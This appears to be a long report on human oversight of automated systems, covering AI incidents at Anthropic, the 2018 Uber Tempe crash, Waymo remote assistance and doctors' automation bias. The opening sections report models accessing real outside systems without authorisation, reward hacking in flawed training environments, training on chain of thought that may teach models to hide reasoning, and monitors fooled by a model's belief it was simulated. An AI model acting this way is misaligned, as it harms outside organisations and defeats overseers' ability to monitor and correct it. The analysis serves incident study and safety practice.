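Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same simulation. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to their behavior on real systems.

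AISI's tests are further evidence that models can behave this way without a false prompt. The institute stated which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, yet it identified 19 events in which models overstepped. But it hadn't told them how they could use the internet, so incomplete instructions may have contributed too.

The two readings mostly explain different things. The open connection explains how a model in a test could reach a real company, but not why one model stopped and another kept going. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in an isolated environment. The September reading is better supported than the July one, but the detailed evidence for it comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access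 to transcripts and staff.

### Mistakes in training and live service

If the models' behaviour was partly to blame, the way people configured their training may have caused some of it. In reinforcement learning, a model trains in many environments, each consisting of a task and a program that scores the model's attempt. In a badly built environment, the model may be able to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

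By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In February it had rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model showed signs of reward hacking, such as addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Automated monitors had already flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

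Anthropic also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Developers read this text to find out what the model is doing. If training rewards or penalises it, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and hide the rest. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, but several misconfigurations in its software had let it happen. Its post doesn't name the models affected. Such training can damage evidence that investigators need later, including evidence about incidents like those of 2026.

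To test the effects of badly built training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Faulty environments can therefore produce reckless behaviour if they make up enough of a model's training. In August, the company suspected that such environments had contributed to the incidents.

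Its September findings are less clear. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but these did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. The link between faulty environments and the incidents remains a plausible hypothesis.

A missing safeguard, like an open connection, can go unnoticed in live service. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, based on the company's August 2026 risk report, that these filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. A filter that rarely has anything to block is hard to distinguish from one that isn't running, whether someone forgot to switch it on or decided to leave it off. An engineer can tell the difference by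 regularly sending a test message that the filter should block.

### Tracing the main case from practice to outcome

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for finding the causes of incidents like Anthropic's. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on the world through tools such as a browser. The researchers adapted methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's error.

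The framework groups causes into three categories. System factors are features of the agent, such as its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task it receives, the tools it can use and the information it encounters. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The researchers use "cognitive" to classify behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

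None of the listed causes covers a company's working practices, although the aviation method the researchers cite has a level for them. The first row of the table adds that level.

| Link in the chain | In Anthropic's tests | Change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisational practice | turnarounds of 48–72 hours; a misunderstanding about the setup | common practices for all outside testers; Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each setup |
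| System factors | no misuse filters; possible effects of faulty training environments | real-time blocking; more review of training environments |
| Contextual factors: tools | an open internet connection | no internet by default; a check before every evaluation |
| Contextual factors: task and information | a false statement, no stated limits and, in one test, a real company's name | explicit limits in every prompt; Irregular calls for rechecking names before each run |
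| Cognitive errors | discounting signs that a target was real; not checking for permission | new pre-release tests for both |

The outcome was unauthorised access to real systems. The errors in the configuration and the prompt weren't independent, because both reflected the same false belief. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompt's false statement may have led the models to doubt whether the systems they saw were real, so it may have weakened the last defence, the models' own judgment.

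Under Anthropic's new rules, testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, while the second becomes false. Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target is more likely to look elsewhere. Semafor reports that Irregular has gone further and cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Staff can forget written rules, especially when they have two or three days to finish a job, but an automatic check of the connection doesn't depend on memory.

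Some of the new monitoring may share the weakness of the model it monitors. When Anthropic tried several kinds of monitor on the recorded incidents, its live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Because such monitors depend on the reasoning of the model they check, adding more of them would probably help little.

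Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs of what an agent received, wrote and did, and details of its software and tools. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because the transcripts still existed. It has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but said in July that it couldn't yet release the others without exposing the affected organisations. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance how to share such records, so that investigators don't have to negotiate access after an incident.

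## A safety driver and a self-driving car in the Tempe crash of 2018

Developers who test self-driving cars on public roads often put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the software and take over when it fails. This form of human oversight requires the driver to notice a failure within seconds, perhaps after weeks without one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

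### How the software classified the pedestrian

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk. To avoid her, the software had to predict where she was going. It could do this by extending an object's recent movement or by assigning the object a likely goal based on its category, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle.

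Both methods of predicting Herzberg's path failed. Whenever the software changed an object's category, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only while it classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Category | Prediction or action |
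| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle or unknown, alternating | stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
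| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; emergency; start of a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | end of the delay; audible alert and a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | operator takes the wheel |

The software took 4.4 seconds from first detection to recognise an emergency, and the car covered about 85 metres in that time. Uber knew that people crossed roads this way and used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to look out for them, but it made no similar provision in its software.

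### The delay and the limits on braking

Uber deliberately programmed the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for very hard or very sudden braking, the software delayed braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. If the hardest braking that Uber allowed could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake that hard. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

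The delay probably mattered less than Uber's limits on braking. The software could decelerate the car at no more than 7 m/s², and could build up to that rate by only 5 m/s² each second. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have reduced the speed by about

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s,

or 8 mph, and hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph rather than 39. The police found that the car itself could brake at about 9 m/s², which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. The recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from her at that moment. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

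The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Fortune (2018), this was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives two more specific reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain got broadly similar results with a real Volvo and a dummy.

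### The safety driver and her employer

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months before the crash. On the night of the crash, a camera in the car recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Her last began six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it.

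Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. But her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). In either case, she wasn't watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

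Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time (0.34² ≈ 0.12). This calculation leaves out the second person's influence on the first, which may have been more important, since few people would watch television at work beside a colleague whose job was to record what went wrong.

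Uber could have discovered the problem from its own cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors usually checked the video only after someone reported an infraction, and Uber didn't record the number of checks, so we can't calculate a human error probability (HEP) from the 18 cases. They were still a warning, and Uber removed the second person from its cars partway through that period. The self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

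### One active error and many latent conditions

| Error or weakness | Type | Change after the crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safety driver looking down | active error | a camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away |
| no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | latent condition | new goal in the software |
| loss of earlier positions with each new category | latent condition | positions kept |
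| delay and weak braking in emergencies | latent condition | no delay; faster build-up of braking, even when a crash is unavoidable |
| no backup from Volvo's emergency braking | latent condition | Volvo's system active |
| one person in the car | latent condition | two people |
| rare checks of video | latent condition | automatic reports to supervisors |
| no safety division or formal safety plan | latent condition | a separate safety department |
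| no review of test plans by Arizona | latent condition | none by November 2019 |

If Vasquez was using her own phone, her active error was also a violation. Herzberg's decision to cross doesn't fit either type, since she wasn't operating the system. She had taken methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgment, and signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, which was a latent condition in the road. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

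The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

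This order is open to question. The NTSB had good reason to think that an attentive driver would have prevented the crash or reduced its severity, but the simulations suggest that Volvo's emergency braking would have done so too. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software braked the car more than four seconds before the original impact. Any one of several changes could have saved Herzberg, so inattention wasn't necessarily the main cause. Replacing Vasquez with another driver would have left every latent condition in place, which is James Reason's objection to focusing on the person nearest the accident. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber's managers had also become complacent, because they dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

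Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, and said that a crash was only a matter of time after the company put her in the car alone.

### Why watching a reliable system is hard

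Thirty-five years before the crash, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described work like Vasquez's in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers saw operators as unreliable and replaced them with automatic controls. The designers then asked the same operators to supervise those controls and handle whatever the machines couldn't, work she called "very boring but very responsible".

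The first difficulty is vigilance. Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments from around 1950, that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that people can't reliably watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone must notice when the alarm fails.

The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. That is plausible after 73 trips, though nobody can know whether she would have watched a less reliable car more closely. Her case is not a clear example of vigilance fading over time, because although she had been on public roads for 39 minutes, she had put her phone in the console before leaving the garage.

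Dangerous failures are also too rare for the person watching to learn from them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If a failure this serious happened once in 50,000 trips, a driver who had made 73 trips would have had about a 0.15% chance (73 / 50,000) of having met one. She would have learned from nearly every trip that looking away did no harm. The research that the NTSB reviewed also found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Bainbridge advised against staging extra failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She recommended practice on simulators, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training.

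A person who notices a failure must still work out what is happening before they can respond usefully. Bainbridge observed that plant operators on manual control sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can act only on minimal information. Data from the Tempe car show that, under easier conditions about 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took control three seconds after an alert signalled that the software was disengaging. At 45 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in that time. In the crash, she looked up about one second before the impact, and the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before it. Her earlier takeover took about three times as long as she had in the crash, although a single response can't establish how long a takeover normally takes.

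Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the system. Uber's design instead reduced automatic braking in the emergencies that left a person the least time to react. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but Uber's software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg without alerting the safety driver.

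### Drivers of partly automated cars

Many ordinary drivers now have a similar job. Partial automation can steer a car and keep its distance from traffic, but the driver must watch the road constantly. The NTSB listed inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter.

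After the Florida crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged and to alert drivers who are not. Uber introduced such a system when it resumed testing in December 2018. A camera tracked the driver's attention, and if the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and reported it to a supervisor.

A chime three seconds into Vasquez's last look would have left her three seconds, about as long as she took to respond to the earlier alert, but a chime after four seconds would have left only two. The reports to her supervisor might have helped more, because seven of her 23 looks down in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. But the other 16 would not have triggered a three-second limit. A camera also can't tell whether a driver with her eyes on the road is paying attention. Bainbridge saw the same weakness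 in making plant operators keep a log to stay alert, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

### Remote staff who assist driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, estimated in January that 3,067 vehicles were using one generation of Waymo's driving system. By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

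In some difficult situations, a Waymo car sends a question to a remote worker. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that these workers offer guidance and don't drive the cars. A company spokesperson said they mostly answer multiple-choice questions, according to Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026).

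In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. According to the NTSB, six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. The worker's answer was an active error that led the car to pass the bus illegally after correctly stopping.

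Waymo's software had a poor record with school buses too. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo identified a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then continue. It updated the software in November 2025 and said that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the illegal passes continued, and the NTSB is also investigating one on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

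With remote assistance, nobody has to watch the road through long, uneventful periods, because the car signals for help when it needs it. The remote assistant must still understand the scene quickly, which may be harder for someone who joins partway through and sees it only on a screen. The car's software must also detect that help is needed. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late to consult anyone.

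Remote staff can also do things that the software can't. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. One wrong answer in Austin doesn't show how often such workers err. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months.

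### Whether removing the driver removes human error

The usual argument for driverless cars is that people make mistakes. In Senate testimony about the Tempe crash, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 US road deaths in 2018 to human error and said automation could reduce deaths significantly. That may be right, but it doesn't mean that a car without a driver is free of human error. If Uber had run the same car in Tempe without a driver, only three of the nine weaknesses in the earlier table would have disappeared: Vasquez's inattention, the lack of a second person and the rare video checks. People also made the decisions about tracking, braking and safety management, and those decisions would have remained.

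Removing the driver also changes how errors spread. A distracted driver endangers the people around one car, while a software fault can affect every car that runs the software, as the repeated school bus incidents suggest. Such errors are systematic, like those of labellers who all follow the same wrong instruction. An effective software update would likewise protect people around the whole fleet, but the incidents after Waymo's update show that engineers can be wrong about whether a correction works.

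*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to *Ironies of Automation*, sees more value in what people contribute. It argues that specialists tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability to control, though few of their solutions would work without it. The worker who directed the car to the kerb in Santa Monica used that flexibility, and a company that removes the driver has to provide it another way.

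Whether driverless cars are safer overall is a separate question, which depends on how their crashes and injuries per mile compare with those of human drivers in similar conditions. A fleet could have serious design errors and still injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

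## Doctors who follow wrong AI advice

Many hospitals use AI to read scans, suggest diagnoses or estimate risks, and leave the decision to a doctor. Like Uber's safety driver in Tempe, the doctor has to catch the software's errors. But doctors usually have minutes rather than seconds, and they can compare the advice with the patient's history and test results. Even so, doctors in experiments have accepted wrong diagnoses despite contrary evidence, and missed cancers that the software didn't flag.

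### Automation bias, complacency and reasonable trust

Automation bias means relying on automated output instead of one's own checking. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a doctor might treat a patient for heart failure because a program that reads chest X-rays suggested it, although the other tests point to pneumonia. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. A doctor might overlook a shadow on the lung, for instance, because the program marked nothing.

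Complacency, which the NTSB saw behind the Tempe driver's distraction, concerns people's attention, while automation bias shows in their decisions. A doctor who glances at each X-ray for two seconds is complacent even if the program makes no errors that day. Complacency makes errors of omission more likely, but an attentive doctor can still make an error of commission by giving the program's answer too much weight.

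Doctors can reasonably rely on an accurate tool. If a program is right about 95% of patients and a doctor working alone is right about 75%, the doctor will do better by always accepting its answer than by ignoring it. Reliance becomes automation bias when the doctor stops making checks that would have exposed an error. Automation bias is hard to identify from a single wrong decision, because a careful doctor can also check plausible advice, find nothing wrong and accept it. Most experiments record only the final answer, so they measure the harm from wrong advice but not how carefully doctors checked it.

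Doctors can also rely too much on advice from people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians saw the same wrong advice attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### A trial in 13 US states

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured the benefit of accurate AI and the harm from biased AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants completed their survey between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary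 disease was the cause. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of correct judgments.

Two vignettes came without AI and served as the baseline, according to Physician's Weekly (2023). Another six came with a prediction from an AI model that was either accurate or systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see an image-based explanation with each prediction, and the other 231 to see the prediction alone.

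| Change in accuracy from the baseline | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model far exceeded the benefit from the accurate one. Explanations seemed to reduce the harm by about two points, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason, according to Sánchez, is that software usually produces such explanations after the prediction, to approximate how the model reached it, and different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. A convincing explanation may therefore increase a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. Jabbour wants better explanation tools that clinicians can understand, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could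 be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The participants were not treating real patients or working under the usual time pressure. In a hospital, time pressure might make doctors rely on the AI more, while responsibility for a real patient might make them more careful, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in the study.

### How often the advice could be wrong

These results allow a rough estimate of how often AI advice could be wrong before its average benefit disappears. Suppose that a share w of the advice is wrong and has the effect of the biased model, while the rest has the effect of the accurate one. Without explanations, the average benefit is zero when

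(1 − w) × 2.9 − w × 11.3 = 0,

which gives

w = 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20.

With explanations, the result is 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) ≈ 0.33, so the advice could be wrong about one time in three, compared with about one in five without explanations.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Average change, prediction alone | Average change, with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
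| 10% | +1.5 points | +3.1 points |
| 20% | +0.1 points | +1.7 points |
| 30% | −1.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | −2.8 points | −1.0 points |

The calculation treats every prediction from the accurate model as right and every prediction from the biased model as wrong. If only half of the biased model's predictions were wrong, each wrong one did more harm than calculated, and the benefit of advice without explanations would disappear when about 10% of the advice was wrong. The calculation also assumes that wrong advice is spread evenly over easy and hard cases and that all misdiagnoses matter equally.

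A further, doubtful assumption is that doctors react to a wrong answer the same way however rare errors are. Doctors who almost never see the tool make an error may check its answers less, so a more accurate tool could do more harm each time it fails. If errors are common enough to notice, doctors may stop trusting the tool, which limits the harm but loses the benefit.

A hospital that tracks only its average accuracy can also miss harm to particular patients. When 10% of the advice is wrong and the advice comes without explanations, doctors' average accuracy is still 1.5 points above the baseline, but it is 11.3 points below the baseline for the patients whose doctors get wrong advice. If the model is biased against one group, such as older patients, the whole loss falls on that group.

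### Mammograms with wrong or missing prompts

In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw a suggested category for each image and believed that it came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

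| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. This table compares right advice with wrong advice, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared each with no advice. The gap between right and wrong advice in their trial was 14.2 points (2.9 + 11.3) when the advice came without explanations, compared with 37 to 60 points for the radiologists. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to the difference. The task may have too, since a radiologist who is unsure between two neighbouring categories has little reason to reject a suggestion of either.

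Sánchez warns against applying the radiologists' figures to ordinary screening. The researchers invented the suggestions, 30% of which were wrong. That error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers.

Errors of omission can be just as serious. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases on which the AI failed.

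MASAI, a much larger Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, found that AI can still improve breast screening overall. It compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

MASAI also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. If readers had been overlooking many more cancers because the AI hadn't flagged them, the rate should have been higher with AI. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Some readers may still have missed cancers they would have found without AI, but the trial gives no sign that such errors outweighed the extra detections.

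### Language models and trained physicians

Checking a language model's diagnosis can be harder than checking a mark on a scan. A radiologist can look again at the marked spot, but a physician checking a written diagnosis may have to work through the whole case. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why doctors benefit less from language models, though no trial has tested the idea.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 physicians worked on complex vignettes, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians might have ignored its correct suggestions or asked it poor questions, but the trial didn't determine why they gained so little.

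Training does not reliably protect physicians from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

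Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the vignettes contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the group with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the vignettes with errors. This average includes physicians who never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

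Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. As in the mammogram experiment, the advice was also wrong far more often than a good model's would be.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found less cause for concern. The researchers compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers concluded that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But similar notes don't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

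### Detection rates after AI use in colonoscopy

Doctors who get used to AI may also perform worse without it. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that may become cancer, on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with AI and 40.4% without it.

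In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The patients examined without AI may have been different in the second period, for example if doctors used AI more often for those at high risk. The rate could also have varied with the season or already been falling. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some other factors, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

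*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
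| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, which is outside that range, but the two studies counted different growths.

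One explanation is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors work without AI again. But their trial wasn't randomised either. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced ones reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first. They may have improved with practice in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

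### Judging first, accountability and practice

One possible remedy for automation bias is to have doctors form a judgment before they see the AI's advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who judged first scored 75% before seeing the advice and 82% after. Those who saw the advice first scored 85%, but the difference from 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the advice first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

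This result is weak evidence against judging first, because the researchers hadn't put errors into the advice. The model scored 87% on its own, so physicians who followed it closely would tend to do well. The trial can't show who would have resisted wrong advice better. But judging first did let the researchers compare each physician's answers before and after seeing the advice, which a hospital that shows the advice first can't do. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physician saw the advice.

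Having physicians judge a case first can also make the AI less useful as a second opinion. The physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, and 3% of the time when it wasn't. The solution is to have the physician and the model each answer before either is shown the other's answer.

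Another remedy is to warn doctors when the advice is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 72 physicians trained to use AI. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Those shown this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. This gain is about half the size of the loss from wrong advice in the earlier trial of physicians with such training, though the two trials used different models.

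The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped. The errors were also deliberate, which probably made them easier for other models to spot than ChatGPT's own errors. Kohli's nine language models often gave the same wrong answer, and the traffic light would show green for an error that all the models share.

The evidence for personal accountability comes from outside medicine. Stein cites an experiment in which people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. This suggests that a named doctor should be responsible for each decision, but a signature alone may not make that doctor feel accountable.

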